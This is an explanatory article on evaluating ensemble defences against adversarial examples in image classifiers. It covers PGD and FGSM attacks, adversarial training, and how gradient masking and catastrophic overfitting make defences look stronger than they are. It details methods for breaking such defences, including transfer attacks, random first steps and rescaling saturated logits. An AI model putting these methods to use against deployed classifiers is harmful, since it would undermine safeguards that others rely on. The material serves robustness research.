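# Testing ensemble adversarial defences with attacks other than the training attack, and the risk of gradient masking

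## Ensemble defences, attacks and what robust accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier return the wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. An ensemble defence combines several models, or several outputs of one model, in the hope that no single small change will mislead enough of them at once to produce a wrong label. Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it still labels correctly after a given attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the defence, which makes ensembles more difficult to test than they may appear.

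### What the attacker may do

A classifier network computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The network predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

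For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ such that

$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y.$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$ and needs $f(x')=t$ instead. The limit $\varepsilon$ and the distance measure are part of the threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which gives this definition, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

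Most work on images measures distance in one of three ways:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Every value may change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, so many tiny alterations can cost as little as a few large ones.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ, however strongly each of them differs.

The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel) on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Changing every number by 8 alters all 1,024 pixels and has an $L_2$ length of about 1.74 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Limits on $L_\infty$ size, $L_2$ length and the number of pixels changed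 therefore allow quite different sets of images, and robustness under one may not carry over to another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training only on $L_\infty$ adversarial examples gives limited protection under other distances.

Real attackers don't have to stay within an $L_\infty$ limit. Carlini and colleagues concede this but consider it almost certain that a model that fails within such a small, well-defined range will also fail under more realistic conditions.

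The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or a substitute model trained to behave like it. A transfer attack is computed on one model and applied to another. It often works because networks trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as is standard in cryptography. A defence may still keep secrets that are easy to replace and hard to extract, such as fresh random numbers drawn from a distribution the attacker knows.

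### Attacks that follow the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses this information once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the weights. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This crude method is very effective against undefended networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an undefended network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.3$ on a 0-to-1 scale reduced its accuracy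 to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The search begins at a random point within the limit. Each round takes a step of size $\alpha$ and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any pixel value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 during training. Without the projection, seven such steps could shift a value by 14/255, past the limit of 8/255. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, for distances other than $L_\infty$, the steepest direction under that distance replaces the sign of the gradient.

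*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced an attack that looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label. The attack minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs that label. A binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ for which the attack still succeeds.

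Some evidence suggests that PGD is about as good as a gradient attack can be, at least on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. However, PGD could easily increase the loss of the networks they tested, and a defence can make the loss harder for PGD to increase.

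### Adversarial training

The same authors wrote the defender's problem as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current weights on each batch of images, updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and the method used for this approximation is called the training attack.

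Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also needs larger networks and much more computation. Ensembles were appealing partly because they might provide robustness without these drawbacks.

### Members and combining rules

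An ensemble has $M$ members $f_1,\dots,f_M$, each of which produces a list of logits, and a combining rule that makes one prediction out of them. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *MORA*, a study from 2022, write the common rules in a single formula,

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h\big(f_m(x)\big),$$

with the label of the largest entry of $F(x)$ as the prediction. If $h$ is softmax, the ensemble averages probabilities. If $h$ leaves the logits alone, it averages logits. If $h$ puts a one at the member's top label and zeros elsewhere, the ensemble takes a vote. A randomised ensemble works differently: for each prediction it draws one or more members at random, so the same image can receive different labels on different occasions.

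The rule for combining members' outputs can decide the ensemble's answer. Suppose one member gives cat a lead of 6 logit units over dog, and two others each give dog a lead of 1.5. Averaging the logits gives cat, with a mean lead of 1 unit. Averaging the probabilities gives dog, since the cat probabilities are roughly 0.998, 0.18 and 0.18, with a mean of 0.45. A majority vote gives dog by two to one, and picking one member at random gives cat a third of the time. When logits are averaged, one very confident member can override two mildly confident ones, and an attacker can exploit this. Yu and colleagues did so on three published defences, changing the answer of logit-averaging ensembles while most of their members were still right.

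### The hope behind ensembles

Three similar networks offer little more protection than one if adversarial examples transfer easily between them, so designers of ensemble defences train the members to differ. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, illustrate the idea with overlapping circles. Each circle contains the directions of change that mislead one member. An attack on the ensemble has to lie where circles overlap, and training should make that overlap small. No member needs to be robust by itself. Each can keep using the fragile image features that help it classify clean images, provided the others use different ones.

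Five defences of this kind, all published between 2019 and 2021, come up again and again in the literature on testing:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, rewards members for distributing probability over the wrong labels in different ways.
- GAL (gradient alignment loss), the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi, penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions.
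- EMPIR, by Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, combines one ordinary network with two or three whose weights and internal signals use only a few bits.
- DVERGE, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trains each member to label correctly images that carry the features by which the other members go wrong.
- TRS (transferability reduced smooth ensemble), from *TRS* (2021), penalises similar gradients and also gradients that change quickly from one image to the next.

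The smoothness penalty in TRS addresses a gap in the reasoning behind GAL. A gradient describes the loss at only one point. Two members can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted label changes) very close together, so one change moves the image across both. *TRS* calls a model $\beta$-smooth if moving the image by a distance $d$ changes its loss gradient by at most $\beta d$, and proves that smooth members with dissimilar gradients limit transfer.

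Low transfer between members is not enough to protect an ensemble against a white-box attacker. An attack computed on one member tends to fail on the others, but another point within the same limit may still mislead them all, and an attacker with access to every member can search for it directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only against black-box transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues also aimed mainly at those attacks and suggested adding adversarial training for white-box protection. Using stronger white-box attacks, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented ADP and EMPIR in 2020, and in 2022 Yu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences they tested to 0% or close to it on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.02, smaller than 8/255.

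### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

The quantity a defender would like to know is the worst-case accuracy $R^*$, the share of test images for which *every* allowed change leaves the label correct. An attack $A$ tries only some of those changes, and yields $R_A$, the share of images that it fails to break. An image that survives every allowed change also survives the ones $A$ tried, so

$$R^* \le R_A \quad\text{for every attack } A \text{ that respects the limit.}$$

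A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, because it produces an adversarial example that can be inspected. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it. Checking every possible image is infeasible, since trying only the highest and lowest allowed settings for each of the 3,072 values would already require $2^{3072}$ images. Random trials help little when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

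Results for a single network make the dependence on the attack plain. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with the limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on clean images | 86.0% |
| FGSM | a separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
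| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Someone who had run only the attack in the second row would have reported near-perfect robustness. The lowest figure is the most informative, and later work supported it. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence a year later and measured 47%.

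For the same reason, an average over several attacks is a poor summary of robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, Sen and colleagues reported a mean accuracy over four attacks of 26.8% for EMPIR and 11.6% for a single ordinary network, a gain of about 15 points. Under PGD, the strongest of the four attacks, the figures were 13.6% and 10.7%, a gain of about 3 points. Most of the average gain therefore came from attacks that worked less well on the ensemble.

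A mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the label gives a lower bound on robustness, but Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that proofs were much harder to obtain than attacks. Most published figures for ensembles come from attacks, which give upper bounds. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that none can work.

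### Gradient masking

An attack can miss adversarial examples because it ran for too few steps, or because the gradients it follows are misleading. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead attacks to adversarial examples that exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. An extreme case is a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training picture, because such a classifier has no gradient to follow.

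The loss is like the height of the ground in a fenced field, with the original image at the centre and the fence marking the limit on changes. The classifier errs on high ground in one corner. A gradient attack moves uphill by following the local slope. If the ground around the centre is flat, the slope gives no direction. If small, sharp ridges cover it, the attack stops at the top of the nearest one. In both cases the high ground in the corner is still there, and an attack that takes a different route can reach it.

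Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, flattened the loss surface. It cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* attributes this to distillation shrinking the gradients around the training images. FGSM failed when computed directly on a distilled network, but adversarial examples computed on an undistilled substitute transferred to it. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried, using white-box attacks with an objective that was easier to optimise. The 0.5% figure therefore reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks much more than the robustness of the network.

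The same symptom appeared in an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples with a perturbation limit of 0.15. When the attacker's limit was 0.3, FGSM computed on the network itself succeeded on 10% of images, while examples transferred from a substitute model succeeded on 39%. The attacker with less information did better, which should not happen if the network's own gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

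Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built, and distinguished three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary between evaluations because the defence uses random numbers. Vanishing and exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, typically after a long chain of computations. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

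The rule that combines the members' outputs can mask an ensemble's gradients even when each member has good gradients. For example, a vote has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Masking can also arise in a model with no unusual components, when training adapts the network to the one attack used to generate its training examples.

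## How training against one attack teaches a model to weaken that attack

Adversarial training updates the same weights that determine the gradient the training attack follows. The loss on attacked images can therefore fall because the network gets better at classifying difficult images, or because its gradient no longer helps the attack produce them. Training the members of an ensemble on adversarial examples carries the same risk, however many networks it contains.

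### Two minima of single-step training

Single-step training saves time by using one gradient step where PGD would take many. With FGSM as the training attack, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x_F,y)\big].$$

Here $x_F$ is the FGSM example computed with the current weights $\theta$, so the weights affect the loss twice, once directly and once through $x_F$. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, argued that a sufficiently flexible network can minimise this objective in two very different ways. At a robust minimum $\theta^*$, no allowed change produces a high loss:

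$$L(\theta^*,x_F,y)\;\approx\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta^*,x',y)\;\approx\;0.$$

At a degenerate minimum, images with a high loss exist within the limit, but FGSM misses them:

$$L(\theta^*,x_F,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta^*,x',y).$$

The training loss is low in both cases, so it does not reveal which kind of minimum a training run has reached.

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image and moves to the edge of the allowed range as if the slope stayed the same all the way. Even a small dent in the loss surface can make that slope misleading. Suppose that, in the fenced field described earlier, the high ground lies in the east but the few centimetres around the centre rise towards the west. FGSM then jumps all the way to the western fence and lands on low ground.

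At a degenerate minimum, the attack itself has become weaker, so the FGSM examples it produces are easy for other networks to classify too. In ordinary overfitting, the network would have memorised how to handle FGSM examples that still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues compare this weakening of the attack to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

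### Evidence from Inception v3

The main evidence came from Inception v3, an image classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their training attack, Step-LL, is a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least likely:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big).$$

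With perturbations limited to 16/256, the trained network resisted single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks still broke it, but they transferred poorly between networks, so Kurakin and his co-authors expected the trained network to be safe against black-box attackers.

Tramèr and colleagues first measured how close Step-LL came to the worst case. Nobody can compute the true maximum of the loss, so they used the loss reached by an iterative attack instead. The approximation ratio is the single-step loss divided by this reference value. On 1,000 test images, it averaged 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one, so training made an already poor approximation much worse. The ratio fell similarly for a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, from 17% to 8%.

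The direction of the attack had also changed. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The average length of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished. Near each image, the loss had become steep in directions that did not lead to adversarial examples.

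Transfer attacks confirmed that those examples still existed. The table gives the error rates of two versions of Inception v3 on 10,000 images attacked with Step-LL. A higher error rate means a more successful attack.

| Examples computed on | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error of adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% (white-box) | 35.6% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.6% (white-box) |
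| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The white-box attack was by far the strongest against the ordinary network, as expected, but the weakest against the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network mislabelled 22.0% of clean images. The white-box attack raised that error rate by less than five percentage points, while adversarial examples from any of the other four networks raised it by at least thirteen.

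The FGSM-trained MNIST network described earlier showed the same reversal. The reversal is paradoxical because an attacker with full access can also use transfer attacks, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best transfer attack. The 26.6% therefore shows that one white-box method failed, and testers now treat such a reversal as a warning sign of gradient masking. The middle column supports the same reading. Examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled the ordinary Inception v3, which had no defence, less often than examples from Inception v4 or the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 did.

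### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading part of the loss surface is confined to a small region around each image, an attacker can leave that region before measuring the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a new single-step attack. In its FGSM form it is

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z),\quad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big).$$

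The attack first moves every pixel value up or down at random by $\alpha$, then takes one gradient step of size $\varepsilon-\alpha$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon/2$, the setting used on ImageNet, the two moves either add up to the full $\varepsilon$ or cancel out for each pixel value. If the random signs are unrelated to the gradient, about half of the pixel values end where they started. On a smooth loss surface, this cancellation should make the attack weaker than plain FGSM.

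Adding a random first step to Step-LL made the attack much stronger, raising the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so for this network a random first step was more useful than a step along its own gradient. Two gradient steps did better on the other four networks in the comparison. The random step also raised the error of the ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%, which suggests that loss surfaces are generally somewhat rough close to the data.

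Training on the random-step attack did not solve the problem at first. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way scored above 90% against the random-step attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. Input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training, helped one of their MNIST architectures. Adversarial training reduced that architecture's approximation ratio from 25% to 8% with input dropout, compared with 23% to 1% without it. Input dropout did little for their other architectures, and earlier work had found that it reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

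### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Degenerate minima exist because the network being trained influences the strength of its own training examples. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed Ensemble Adversarial Training, which takes some of the examples from other networks. Those networks only supply examples, and a single network makes the predictions, so the method does not produce an ensemble defence despite its name.

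The procedure starts with a few trained networks whose weights stay fixed. In each batch, Step-LL examples replace half of the images. The source of these examples alternates at random between the network in training and one of the fixed networks. Updates to the network in training cannot weaken examples computed on a fixed network, so the only way to lower the loss on them is to label them correctly.

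To test the result, Tramèr and colleagues transferred 20 attacks from networks not used in training and recorded the highest error. All figures in the table are for Inception v3.

| Training method | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial, own examples only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble Adversarial Training, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
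| Ensemble Adversarial Training, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The network with the best white-box Step-LL result did worst of the three adversarially trained networks against transferred examples. Gradient masking also decreased, as the approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, and a second gradient step was again more effective than a random one.

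A theorem describes what this kind of training can promise. Let $\mathcal{A}_1,\dots,\mathcal{A}_k$ be the fixed attackers that supply the training examples and $\mathcal{A}^*$ a future attacker. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every model $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat R(h,\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}})-R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}},\mathcal{A}^*)+2R_N(\mathcal{H})+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right).$$

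Here $\hat R$ is the average loss on $N$ training examples, and $R$ is the expected loss on the future attacker's examples. $R_N(\mathcal{H})$ measures how flexible the class of models is and shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The important term is the discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}$, which is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models agree on the training attackers' examples and how often they agree on the future attacker's.

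Low loss on the training attackers guarantees, under the theorem, a bounded loss on a future attacker similar to them. The theorem covers only black-box attackers whose examples do not depend on the finished network. It excludes white-box attackers because they compute examples from the finished weights. It also guarantees little against a black-box attacker with a much stronger method, because the discrepancy term becomes large and the bound becomes loose.

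Both gaps mattered in practice. Under white-box attacks with a random first step or several gradient steps, the new networks had error rates similar to the 64.8% and 58.3% of the earlier adversarially trained Inception v3. They did well against transfer attacks at first. An Inception ResNet v2 trained with the method came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition for defences, averaging 95.3% accuracy on images the organisers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so other teams could compute white-box attacks on it. The overall winner of the competition, which used a different technique, fell to 11.8% accuracy against some of the submitted attacks. Another entry, which altered images at random before passing them to the released network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against all of them.

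By April 2020, improved transfer attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and no access to the released network's weights had reduced its accuracy to 22%. In an update to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that multi-step adversarial training had superseded their results on ImageNet. Training on examples from fixed networks had reduced gradient masking but had not produced white-box robustness.

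### When a multi-step training attack is too weak

PGD makes a degenerate minimum harder to reach but does not rule it out. Distorting the loss only near the original image is no longer enough to misdirect the whole attack. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found a failure in a setting where the best possible accuracy under attack is known in advance. They trained an MNIST network against changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker can then set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is about 10% accuracy with ten digits.

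The network nevertheless scored 80% against the PGD attack used in training, which took 25 steps of 0.05 at this limit. With 1,000 steps of 0.01, accuracy fell to 30%. When the attack took 2,000 steps and followed the gradient itself instead of its sign, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%. Even under the strongest of these attacks, the measured accuracy was higher than the network's true accuracy under attack could be.

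Shaeiri and colleagues then trained the network again with 200 steps of size 0.005. The training loss doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and accuracy under the new training attack was 30%. The first network's training loss had therefore been low mostly because the attack was weak. However, none of the stronger PGD settings they tried reduced the accuracy of a network trained with a limit of 0.4. A number of steps that is adequate at one limit can thus be misleading at a slightly larger one.

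A defence that makes gradients unreliable can also undermine the adversarial training added on top of it. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested adaptive attacks on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which signals are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient is valid only over minute distances. An adversarially trained version had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each step reduced this to 0.16%, far below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training. The training attack had rarely found real adversarial examples, so the network had little chance to learn to resist them.

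### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training in 2020 by showing that FGSM with a random start and well-chosen step sizes could produce networks about as robust as those trained with PGD. They also identified its characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks collapses within a few epochs (passes through the training data), often within one, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this sudden collapse from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

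A model can correctly classify most examples from its training attack and none from another attack. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start and a limit of 16/255. At the end of training, it correctly labelled 80.8% of clean images and 76.6% of FGSM examples, but 0.00% of examples from ten-step PGD. GradAlign, which tries to prevent this collapse by keeping gradients at neighbouring points aligned, ended at 69.5% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD, with a collapse in all three runs.

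Detailed measurements by Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, show what happens during such an event. Pan trained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves:

- accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
- accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%;
- the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

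The last of these measurements had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02 on Inception v3 nine years earlier. A weak multi-step attack would have hidden the collapse. Accuracy measured under three PGD steps of 2/255, which together cannot reach the limit of 8/255, rose to 86% even though ten steps broke the network.

Pan also tested whether the training loss could have returned the network to a robust solution. A running average of the weights over recent updates stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. This closely fits the two-minima account, because a robust solution and a degenerate one lay close together and the training loss barely changed between them.

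A collapsed network may resist only the exact step size used in training. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call this epsilon overfitting. One of their networks, trained at 8/255, kept high accuracy under FGSM steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. A smaller attack should be easier to resist, so running FGSM at several step sizes can expose the problem with little computation. They also found that comparing the gradient used to make the attacked image with the gradient at the attacked image gives an early warning. This adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients. In one run the two began to diverge around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

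Researchers do not agree on why the collapse occurs. Zhao and colleagues liken it to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that a network learns to associate with a label. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so its perturbation can carry information about that label. One of their collapsed networks, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, was more accurate on FGSM examples (47.4%) than on clean images (39.4%). When they penalised perturbation patterns shared by images of the same class, the CIFAR-10 network ended with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of 0.00%. This is good evidence that such patterns contribute to the collapse. They cannot fully explain gradient masking in single-step training, because Step-LL does not use the true label and still weakened on Inception v3. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* offers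 another partial explanation, which is that collapsed networks almost completely lose the features that several classes share.

Better single-step methods exist. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods using the same networks and settings. On CIFAR-10, the best published single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.5% but took more than twice as long. Other single-step methods were unreliable. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. SSAT scored 51.5% under 50 steps of PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of 13 points, compared with fewer than 4 for the multi-step reference. Fifty steps of PGD were therefore not enough to measure how robust single-step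 training had made SSAT's networks.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD drops by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four with it, though Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also relies on PGD to detect a collapse, and in one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

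## How combining several models hides useful gradients

Gradient masking can arise in an ensemble even when its members were not trained against an attack. In a deterministic ensemble, the main causes are saturated probabilities, members' gradients that cancel, votes with no usable derivative, and numerically unstable code. Drawing members at random creates further difficulties.

### Saturated probabilities

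Consider an ensemble of two members that averages probabilities and has only two labels to choose from. One number then describes each member's output: the logit $a_m$ by which the correct label leads the wrong one. The member gives the correct label the probability $\sigma(a_m)=1/(1+e^{-a_m})$, and the ensemble gives it

$$P=\tfrac12\big(\sigma(a_1)+\sigma(a_2)\big).$$

The attacker wants to lower $P$, whose gradient is

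$$\nabla P=\tfrac12\sum_{m=1}^{2}\sigma(a_m)\big(1-\sigma(a_m)\big)\,\nabla a_m .$$

Suppose the two members' logits are 8 and 1. Their gradients are then weighted by factors $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ of about 0.0003 and 0.197, so the second member's gradient gets nearly 600 times as much weight as the first's. The ratio is the same for the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P$, because differentiating the logarithm divides both terms by $P$. PGD keeps only the sign of the combined gradient at each pixel value, so where the members' gradients have opposite signs, the first determines the direction of the step only if it is hundreds of times larger than the second before weighting.

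The prediction, however, depends equally on both members. It flips when $\sigma(a_1)+\sigma(a_2)$ falls below 1. Since $1-\sigma(a_2)=\sigma(-a_2)$, this happens exactly when $a_1+a_2<0$.

Suppose some allowed change lowers the first logit by 6, to 2, and the second by 4, to −3. The sum is then −1, so the result is an adversarial example. PGD would probably miss it because it would concentrate on the second member. It might get that logit down to −5 before reaching the limit, but the sum would still be 3 and the prediction correct. Even then, the second member's gradient would have 20 times the weight of the first's. The weights become equal only when the second logit reaches −8, where the prediction flips anyway.

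In this example, an attacker can avoid the problem by following the gradient of $a_1+a_2$, which weights both members equally. This method is no longer exact with more members or more labels. *StableTTA* (2026) gives three logit vectors for which voting, averaging probabilities and averaging logits produce three different labels. The attacker can still use the members' logits to find a direction, but has to check each candidate image against the real ensemble.

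Saturation also affects single networks. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla L=-(1-p_y)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ and $p_i$ are the logit and probability of label $i$. Every coefficient approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches one. A small gradient would do PGD no harm if computers stored it exactly, since only the sign matters. But with a lead of 18 logit units, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, and the first term disappears while the others survive. At much larger leads, the others become too small to store as well. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients of this kind in two-label classifiers trained on voting data, which often gave one label a probability of exactly 1.

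Dividing the logits by a constant never changes a single network's predicted label but can restore its gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and this rescaling alone made PGD much more effective. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, calculated how much to rescale when the logits are multiplied by $c=T/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits. The relative rounding error is smallest when $c(1-p)$ is largest, where $p$ is the top label's probability after rescaling. This product is small when $c$ is small, and also when $c$ is large because $p$ is then close to 1, so the best value lies in between. With two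 labels, the best $T$ is about 1.28.

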